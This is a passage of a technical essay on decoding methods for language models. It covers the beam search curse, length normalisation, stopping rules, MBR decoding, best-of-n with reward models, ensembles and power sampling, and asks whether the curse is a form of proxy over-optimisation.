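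The gain in BLEU comes from avoiding its penalty for short outputs. At a relative length of 0.87, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.86. Without the penalty, ordinary beam search would have scored about 38.2 and BP-Norm about 36.6. The longer translations matched the human wording slightly less closely, perhaps because they included difficult parts of the sentence that the shorter ones left out. A translation that is 13% too short has usually lost some of the meaning, so the improvement is probably real, but BLEU is a poor measure of its size.

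Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, report that a length correction almost eliminates the harm from wide beams, and that a word reward works slightly better than normalisation. Exact search is a stricter test because it shows what would happen at unlimited width. Adding a token can raise an average score, so Stahlberg and Byrne set a separate threshold for each length. If the best output from beam search averages −0.5 per token, a 20-token output needs a total above −10 to beat it, and a 30-token output needs a total above −15.

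This search is so slow that they report results for only 48.3% of the test sentences:

| Search | BLEU, plain score | BLEU, length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Normalisation removed the decline on these sentences, but even an exact search for the best normalised score did worse than a plain beam of 10. The sentences on which the search finished were probably easier than the rest. The search also considered only a limited range of lengths, so very long outputs could still be a problem.

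Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with the length fixed in advance. BLEU was 37.0, the same as for beam search, when they required the length of the beam's output, and 37.9 when they required the length of the human translation. More thorough search did no harm once the length was right, but in real use there is no human translation to take the length from. A length correction also doesn't prevent copies and wrong-language outputs of normal length.

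### When the search stops

Under a normalised score, an unfinished text can still overtake a finished one, so the search needs a rule for when to stop. Yang, Huang and Ma stop when no unfinished text can score higher than the best finished one. Suppose the best finished text averages −0.40 per token, the best unfinished one has a total of −12, and the maximum length is 25 tokens. Even if every remaining token had a probability of 1, the unfinished text would average −0.48 over 25 tokens, so the search can stop. This rule accounts for the improvement of about 0.9 BLEU between the first two rows of their results. They used the predicted length as the maximum, so a prediction that is too short can still end the search too early.

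Common software uses the cruder rule of stopping at k complete texts, where k is the beam width, and discards everything unfinished. The beam width then controls both how many prefixes the search extends and how long it continues. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, separate the two with a patience factor p, so the search stops after k × p complete texts. With k = 4, the search stops after two complete texts if p is 0.5 and after eight if p is 2.

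They compared this with the textbook version, which here continues until complete texts fill all k places in the beam. The table gives COMET for translation and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, for two sets of news articles:

| Method | English to Polish | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Textbook beam search | 52.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
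| Stop after k complete texts | 52.1 | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| Stop after k × p complete texts | 53.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 |

The researchers set p to 2 for translation, which benefited from a longer search, and to 0.5 for summarisation, which benefited from a shorter one. On both sets of articles, textbook beam search did worse than greedy decoding at widths of only 4 and 6. The common stopping rule removed most or all of that loss with the same model and width.

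Studies that compare beam widths may therefore also be comparing stopping rules, and Kasai and colleagues complain that papers rarely specify which version of beam search they used. This could explain some of the disagreement about length normalisation, although nobody has rerun the conflicting experiments with a single stopping rule. Adding the patience factor requires changing one line of code and slows the search very little. It doesn't change the model's ranking, so a low value protects summaries only by limiting the search.

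### Training the model to rank its own outputs

If wide beams do harm because the model ranks bad texts above good ones, correcting the ranking should remove the harm. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, tried this with an extra stage of training:

1. The trained model writes several candidates for every input in its training data.
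2. A similarity measure compares each candidate with the human-written text for that input.
3. Further training raises the probability of the more similar candidate in a pair and lowers that of the other.

Their most successful version of the third step uses the loss

loss = max(0, β − log P(better) + log P(worse))

where β is the lead that the better candidate should have. With β = 1, a better candidate at −12 and a worse one at −10 give a loss of 3. The loss reaches 0 once the better candidate leads by 1. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

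Zhao and colleagues tested the method mainly on four summarisation data sets, with models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Before the extra training, ROUGE rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased. After it, ROUGE kept rising up to 20 candidates, the most they tested, though the gains were small beyond 10. They saw the same pattern when they drew random samples and returned the most probable one, so the result does not depend on how beam search prunes.

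Extra training changed how the model ranked texts, and the decline in quality from wider beams disappeared even though the search stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that a mismatch between score and quality causes the decline. The new ranking also made length normalisation nearly unnecessary. Dropping normalisation lowered the average ROUGE score by 5.2% before the extra training and by about 0.1% afterwards. Normalisation also more than tripled the rate of repetition in the original model's summaries of Reddit posts. The retrained model repeated itself far less, with or without normalisation.

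A maximum of 20 candidates is far below the widths at which translation systems lose most of their quality. The training also corrects the ranking only of texts that the model produces in a fairly narrow search. A much wider beam could reach an empty or copied text that never appeared among the training candidates, and the model might still give it too high a probability.

The measure of quality is another weakness, because ROUGE measures overlap with human summaries and the training teaches the model to score texts higher when they resemble human summaries. To avoid training directly on ROUGE, Zhao and colleagues computed similarity from the model's internal representations of the texts. But this improved ROUGE by 3.20%, compared with 3.26% when they trained on ROUGE itself, so the two measures seem to give high scores to much the same texts. Human ratings at each number of candidates would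 be stronger evidence.

An earlier method, *BRIO* (2022), also trains a summarisation model to rank candidates. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, BRIO orders a list of candidates by an external metric such as ROUGE and requires a larger margin between candidates further apart in the list. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO scored 23.55 on a version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences, while Zhao and colleagues' model, which had about six times as many parameters, scored 24.18. Those scores support training on rankings but do not show how either model responds to a wider beam.

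Both methods need human-written examples and additional training, and Zhao and colleagues' method also requires generating candidates for the entire training set. This work is only done once. On two data sets, a smaller retrained model with more candidates beat a larger one while using less computation per output.

### Choosing the most representative text

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding leaves the model alone and stops looking for the most probable text. It looks for the text that best agrees with the model's other outputs:

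1. Draw n complete texts at random from the model.
2. Compare each text with all the others, using a similarity measure.
3. Return the text with the highest average similarity.

Suppose the source sentence is "Le train avait du retard" ("The train was late"), and the model produces two translations and a copy of the French. Let the similarity be the share of the other text's words that the candidate contains:

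| Candidate | Compared with the first | Compared with the second | Compared with the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late | – | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The train was very late | 1.00 | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Le train avait du retard | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | 0.23 |

The copy loses even if it is the most probable of the three, because it shares only the word "train" with the others. But the method returns "The train was very late", although the source does not contain "very". Under this measure, extra words can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. If the similarity were instead the share of the candidate's own words that appear in the other text, "The train was late" would win by 0.63 to 0.50.

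*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found the same bias in real systems. For German to French, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR translations averaged 20.9 with a similarity measure that emphasises covering the other text, and 18.0 with one that emphasises avoiding unmatched material. MBR therefore replaces the length bias of probability with the length bias of the similarity measure.

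A short calculation shows why junk has more difficulty winning under MBR. Suppose a share q of the samples are identical copies of the source, and that they have nothing in common with the real translations, whose average similarity to one another is s. In a large pool, a copy has an average similarity of q, and a translation has (1 − q) × s. The copy wins when

q > s / (1 + s)

If s is 0.3, copies have to make up more than 23% of the samples. This threshold does not fall as the number of good wordings grows, unlike the threshold for mode search. Open-ended writing is less well protected because two stories written from the same prompt may have little in common. If s is 0.05, junk has to make up only about 5% of the samples.

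Müller and Sennrich tested this by adding copies to the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about 50% of the outputs from beam search with width 5 were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the outputs from MBR with 100 samples. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the data, MBR scored much higher than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU for Arabic to German. They acknowledge that the test is artificial, since developers can easily filter out copies.

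Translation quality with MBR rose steadily as the number of samples increased from 5 to 100, so MBR showed no beam search curse within this range. But on text from the same source as the training data, it only approached the quality of beam search with a beam of 5. It did better than beam search on two of four unfamiliar kinds of text, where it also produced fewer hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the source text.

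The random samples may be important. Borgeaud and Emerson's range voting also rewards agreement, but it takes its candidates from a beam, and its output still got worse when the beam width increased from 10 to 100. Random samples represent the model's whole distribution, while a wide beam contains only the most probable texts, including bad ones.

MBR takes a lot of computation. With 100 samples per sentence, there are 4,950 pairs to compare, or twice as many comparisons if the similarity measure depends on the order of the two texts. MBR is also hard to evaluate, because Müller and Sennrich found that each similarity measure did best on the evaluation metric it most resembled. A high score on that metric may partly reflect the selection rule.

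### Selecting less strongly

When a reward model ranks the candidates, a system can protect itself by giving the top-scoring candidate only a better chance of winning. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n candidates and picks one at random, with

chance of picking candidate i = exp(λ × scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(λ × score) over all n candidates)

This notation follows Khalaf and colleagues, who develop the method further. The original paper uses the inverse of λ. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Puri and colleagues' particle filtering applies the same kind of rule after every reasoning step.

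With λ fixed, adding candidates eventually stops making the selection stronger, because the chance of returning a text y approaches a limit proportional to P(y) × exp(λ × score). In the earlier example, the model's outputs are 50% good, 49% bad and 1% junk, and the scorer ranks the junk first. If the score is a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, then with λ = 8 and unlimited candidates the output is good 91% of the time, whereas best-of-n would return junk almost every time. With λ = 100, the output is good only 37% of the time, so the danger is now a large λ rather than a large n. Ordinary best-of-6 does slightly better than the soft method in this example, with good output 93% of the time.

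Someone therefore has to choose λ or n. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true quality score. It converts the proxy scores to positions u between 0 and 1 and looks for the setting at which expected quality stops changing. For best-of-n, with r(u) as the true quality at position u, it solves

∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

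The left-hand side is the slope of expected quality as n changes. In the junk example, the solution is n = 6.06, which rounds to the correct answer of 6.

The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, so if quality falls and then rises, the equation gives the worst n instead of the best. Users should therefore check the expected quality at the solution and at a few other settings. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee of a single turning point does not cover soft best-of-n, and that standard ways of estimating its distribution caused numerical instability.

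The first test of the methods used the 60,000 answers whose top scores had been deliberately corrupted. Even when only the top 5% of scores were corrupted, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A second experiment used reward-model errors that arose in training. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters had written 12,600 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the "true" scores. The team trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, sometimes with a quarter of the labels reversed, and tested them on 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell as n increased, stopping at the best n avoided the decline, and soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the peak quality. For proxies that disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best setting was λ = 0,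 which ignores the proxy.

HedgeTune needs some measure of true quality, but only for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model as judge, or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any mistakes in their judgments then affect the chosen setting. Calibration can also miss rare errors. A small calibration set can easily contain no junk, and in the junk example the calculation would then recommend the largest possible n. With 300 outputs, the chance of missing all the junk falls to 5%.

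### Combining several reward models

Different reward models may make different mistakes, so an answer that all of them rate highly is less likely to be overrated. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and lowering the average when the models disagree.

Suppose four reward models score a good answer 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, and a bad answer 3.0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The bad answer has the higher average, 1.05 compared with 0.90, because one model greatly overrates it. Its lowest score is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the good answer, so the second rule, which uses the lowest score, picks the good answer.

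Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. They saw no over-optimisation when they ranked answers by the lowest score from several reward models, or when they penalised disagreement between the models. When they used the average score, quality still fell at large n if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to avoid over-optimisation completely.

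Taking the lowest score protects against a mistake only if at least one model avoids it. If all the models learned from the same data to reward padding, they will all score a padded answer too highly. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding that ensembles work better when each member has its own pretraining, the first stage of learning from general text. Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, and every member must also score every candidate.

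The paper's own method needs much less computation. It uses one shared network to process the answer, adds a small separate output layer for each reward score, and takes the lowest score. But output layers that depend on the same network may miss the same flaws, which could reduce the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

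## Is the beam search curse a case of over-optimising a proxy?

Largely yes. Past some beam width, quality falls while the proxy, the model's own probability, still rises. But probability differs from a reward model's score in what it measures, and a common protection against over-optimisation, a penalty on KL divergence, does not work on a decoder that returns one fixed text. The table compares the curse with best-of-n, where researchers have measured over-optimisation most carefully:

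| | Best-of-n with a reward model | Wider beam with the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | How good a text is | How often a text would occur |
| Score as the search grows | Rises | Usually rises |
| Quality as the search grows | Rises, then can fall | Rises, then can fall |
| Typical harmful outputs | Answers unlike the scorer's training data | Empty, shortened, copied or wrong-language texts |
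| Result with an error-free scorer | The best candidate | Possibly still junk |
| KL divergence from the model | Rises | Usually falls |
| Learning between runs | None | None |

### Where the two match

Ott and colleagues combined the two cases by testing best-of-n with log-probability as the scorer. Quality still eventually fell, so the decline can happen without a learned reward model or the pruning in beam search.

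In both beam search and proxy over-optimisation, much of the damage comes from outputs that random sampling rarely produces, such as empty translations or answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

A better scorer should allow a wider search in both cases, but the evidence is mixed. Larger reward models withstood strong selection better than small ones, but the larger of the two transformers tested by He and colleagues lost more quality with a wide beam. Zhao and colleagues trained models to rank whole texts, which removed the decline in quality for up to 20 candidates.

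### Log-probability as a reward

Developers often train chat models to earn a high reward while staying close to the original model. The similarity becomes exact if log-probability is the reward. Let p be the model's distribution over complete texts and q the distribution of the texts that the system returns. The goal is to choose q to maximise

average of log p(y) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) under q. Substituting this and collecting terms turns the goal into

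−β × average of [log q(y) − (1 + 1/β) × log p(y)] under q

Let α = 1 + 1/β, and let p_α be p(y)^α rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The goal then equals −β × KL(q ‖ p_α) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best q is p_α. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give this solution and note that it tends to the mode as β goes to 0. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, identify it with the "power distribution" that some recent decoding methods aim for.

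With a very large β, α is close to 1 and the system samples at random from the model. With β at 0, it does an exact search. An example shows what happens in between. Suppose a model gives 49.9% of its probability to 10,000 equally likely good texts, 50% to a million equally likely bad texts, and 0.1% to one junk string:

| β | α | Good | Bad | Junk | Average log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
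| very large | 1 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% | −12.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.8% | −10.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 95.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% | −9.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55.4% | 0.0% | 44.6% | −8.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.33 | 4 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% | −7.1 | 6.3 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | −6.9 | 6.9 |

Raising α first removes the bad texts, because each is improbable, and then replaces the good texts with junk. This fits Khalaf and colleagues' definition of inference-time reward hacking, which requires true quality to start falling beyond some threshold while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising.

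Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-probability under p_α. If good texts have quality 1 and all others 0, this covariance is 1.15 at α = 1, −0.07 at α = 2 and −0.74 at α = 3. The same calculation works with a reward model's score in place of log-probability. In both cases, stronger selection starts to lower average quality when higher scores go with lower quality among the texts the system already tends to produce.

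They checked the rule with artificial rewards, some of which rose with log-probability and some of which fell. The gain from sharpening the distribution grew roughly in line with the covariance. Sharpening a model with random weights raised its average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but the model still solved none of the mathematics problems.

Beam search has no exact place on this scale, because it returns one text and may miss the mode. Huang and colleagues describe it, along with greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling, as a heuristic for the same kind of sharpening. They also show that greedy decoding always finds the mode if the mode has more than half of the total probability. Every prefix of the mode then also has more than half, so greedy decoding chooses the mode's next token at each step. In the table, junk reaches 94.2% at α = 4, so a model trained to match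 that distribution would return junk even with a beam width of 1.

### An accurate score can be a bad proxy

Developers train a reward model to estimate quality, so a high score for a bad answer is a mistake. Ordinary language-model training instead aims to match how often texts occur, so a high probability for junk can be accurate, as in Yoshida and colleagues' example of junk in the training data.

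This objection affects how to fix the problem more than whether it counts as over-optimising a proxy. Goodhart's law covers any statistical regularity that people use for control, even if nobody designed it to measure the goal, so probability becomes a proxy for quality when a decoder ranks texts by it. The remedies differ because correcting all of a reward model's errors would make best-of-n sampling safe at any n, whereas the most probable text can be useless even when the language model has no errors.

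Meister and colleagues suggest that the curse may be a "blessing", because beam search gets coherent text from models whose most probable output is often empty. They prove that beam search exactly optimises a different objective, which combines log-probability with an unlimited penalty for departing from the best available set of k prefixes at any step. On this view, a narrow beam restrains the search, and widening it loosens the restraint, much as raising n does in best-of-n. However, this restraint pulls the output towards the greedy text, whereas a KL penalty pulls it towards a random sample.

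### The KL divergence of a single text

Beam search returns the same text every time for a given prompt, so q gives that text y a probability of 1. The KL divergence from the model is then

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1 / p(y)) = −log p(y)

A wider beam that finds a more probable text therefore lowers the KL divergence. In the "train" example from the first section, going from greedy decoding to a beam of 2 raised the output's probability from 0.20 to 0.36, which lowered the divergence from 1.61 to 1.02. Best-of-n instead raises the divergence as n grows. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the divergence is 0 for a single sample, 0.8 for 5 and 3.6 for 100.

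Beam search and best-of-n can still return the same text. For Yan and colleagues' question about the two lights, the best full translation has a KL divergence of about 10.1. If a wider beam returns the empty text, the divergence drops to 9.04. With best-of-n scored by log-probability, the divergence would start at 0 and rise towards the same 9.04, because with enough samples it too would almost always return the empty text. A developer who used rising divergence as a warning would miss the failure in beam search. The failure also falls outside Khalaf and colleagues' definition, which requires the divergence to rise.

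A KL penalty therefore cannot cure the curse in a decoder that returns one fixed text. With log-probability as the reward, the penalised score is

log p(y) − β × (−log p(y)) = (1 + β) × log p(y)

which ranks texts in the same order for every β. If a reward model scores the texts instead, the penalty adds β × log p(y) to each reward and can bring back the fault that the reward model had removed. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the full translation 0.8 and the empty text 0. With β = 0.5, the penalised scores are −4.25 and −4.52, so the full translation wins. With β = 1 they are −9.30 and −9.04, and the empty text wins.

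The penalty can help when the system can return different texts on different runs. In the table above, β = 1 gave a good text 95.2% of the time, but only because the system sampled from p_α. Someone who wants a single fixed output has to correct the score or limit the search in another way.

### Pruning and learning

Beam search does not adapt to the scorer's flaws. Returning one empty translation does not make the decoder more likely to return another, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the scorer overrates. This is a difference between search and training, but best-of-n is also a search method that doesn't learn, and Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation there as well.

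Pruning makes a bigger difference. Best-of-n would need about 5,800 samples to have an even chance of drawing the empty text for the question about the lights. Beam search can find the empty text with far fewer candidates if the beam is wide enough to keep the end-of-sentence token at the first step. A narrower beam prunes that token, so it can never return the empty text, however often the search runs. We therefore can't infer a safe beam width k from a safe n, even for the same model and score.

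### Favouring probable solutions in reasoning tasks

If the beam search curse is a case of over-optimisation, moderately favouring more probable text should help wherever probability and quality are correlated. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this on reasoning tasks by sampling from the power distribution with α = 4, without a reward model or extra training.

This differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. In the "train" example with α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each first word, giving "was" a weight of 0.25 and "arrived" 0.16. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text, then adds up the squares for texts that share a first word. "Was" then has a weight of 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.085, and "arrived" has 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131, so "arrived" becomes the more likely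 first word. Karan and Du see this as a useful kind of planning because it avoids words that lead only to improbable texts, but the same property also favours copies and other junk.

Sampling exactly from this distribution would require adding up the powers of every possible text's probability. Their method approximates it by repeated revision:

1. Write a block of up to 192 tokens at a low temperature.
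2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or reject the new version at random, with a chance that depends on how probable the two versions are.
4. After ten such attempts, go on to the next block.

The chance of accepting a new version is

min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^α × r(old) / r(new))

where r is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other one. If the two values of r are equal, the method accepts a version half as probable as the old one with a chance of 1/16 at α = 4. For a typical mathematics answer, the method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

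The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test. The last column is for models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method:

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
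| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Favouring probable texts helped, although lowering the temperature alone produced more than 60% of the gain in every row. Power sampling did not shorten the answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for plain sampling. Karan and Du found that accuracy was highest at α = 4 and changed little above 2, but they caution that maximising probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning.

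Probability may be a better proxy in mathematics than in translation. Huang and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of Phi-3.5-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, and the correct solutions were noticeably more probable. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper, gives this link between probability and correctness as the reason for sharpening. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the original model's mainly at a few points where the model is unsure how to continue.

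### Do the samplers reach their target?

In the example with one junk string, α = 4 produced junk 94% of the time, but Karan and Du got their best results at that setting. Perhaps reasoning models rank little junk above good solutions. Or perhaps the method never gets close to the power distribution, and its errors keep it away from junk, as search errors do for a narrow beam.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers fall short. They found that as α grows, Karan and Du's method accepts a revision almost only when it makes the text more probable, and then gets stuck. They also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many texts in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster. It matched or beat Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, but it lost diversity, as ordinary beam search does.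 When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts, about eight carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and the final texts came from only six different openings.

They then replaced the sampler with a rule that, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial texts and copies them to refill the pool. This is effectively beam search over blocks of 64 tokens, with random continuations. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 29.7%, below the 31.4% for low-temperature sampling. Searching for probable text therefore helped with maths problems but seemed to slightly hurt performance on science questions.

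Length affected the results here, as it does in translation. The same model scored 67.2% on MATH500 when Talwar and colleagues chose among complete solutions by average log-probability per token. Choosing by total log-probability instead lowered the score to 62.6%, no better than a single low-temperature sample.

Talwar and colleagues also avoided the sampling problem by training models directly towards the power distribution, with log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty, as in the derivation above. At α = 4, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers. They conclude that the samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the power distribution. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded something similar about beam search. Training can collapse for other reasons, but the theory predicts short answers when short texts are the most probable.

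The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse. Its score rose from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. The paper suggests that chat training had taught the model how long an answer should be. Both improved scores also beat the highest best-of-n scores, 77.0% and 36.5%, which does not fit the paper's general conclusion that best-of-n matches or exceeds sharpening.

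Other attempts to train sharpening into a model have worked. Tomihari and Sato trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on texts from Karan and Du's sampler, which raised its MATH500 score with plain sampling from 50.8% to 64.3%. If the sampler rarely produces very short answers, a model trained on its texts would not learn to write them. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that a trained model gained 11.6 points while generating only one answer, compared with 12.4 points from a search over 16 candidates.

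Results on harder problems are less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% with standard sampling to 13.8%, or little more than one extra problem per run. On 90 problems from earlier years, accuracy stayed at 10.0%, below the 11.1% for greedy decoding. Over the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

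*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which presents another faster method, takes the early successes as strong support for the idea that base models already have most of the reasoning ability credited to reinforcement learning. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that probability is a safe target. A method can produce good solutions when it favours probable text moderately, and still produce short or repetitive ones when it favours such text more strongly.

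### Who draws the comparison

Dalal and colleagues explicitly make the link to over-optimisation. They cite Goodhart's law and describe their limit on the number of candidates as "analogous" to the n at which quality starts to fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the random noise in their theory does not explain a model's consistent preference for empty or copied translations.

Berdoz and colleagues also draw the comparison, but for a score based on preference training rather than the model's plain probability. Huang and colleagues explicitly treat log-probability as a reward, but mainly to explain how a model could improve without outside feedback. They call this choice simple and stylised, and assume that the most probable answer is a useful one. Tomihari and Sato replace that assumption with their covariance condition, which allows for harm as well as improvement.

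Talwar and colleagues describe the power samplers as a search guided by probability. Of these results, their failed training run is the closest to the beam search curse, because it used log-probability as an explicit reward and ended up producing short outputs, a problem long known in translation.
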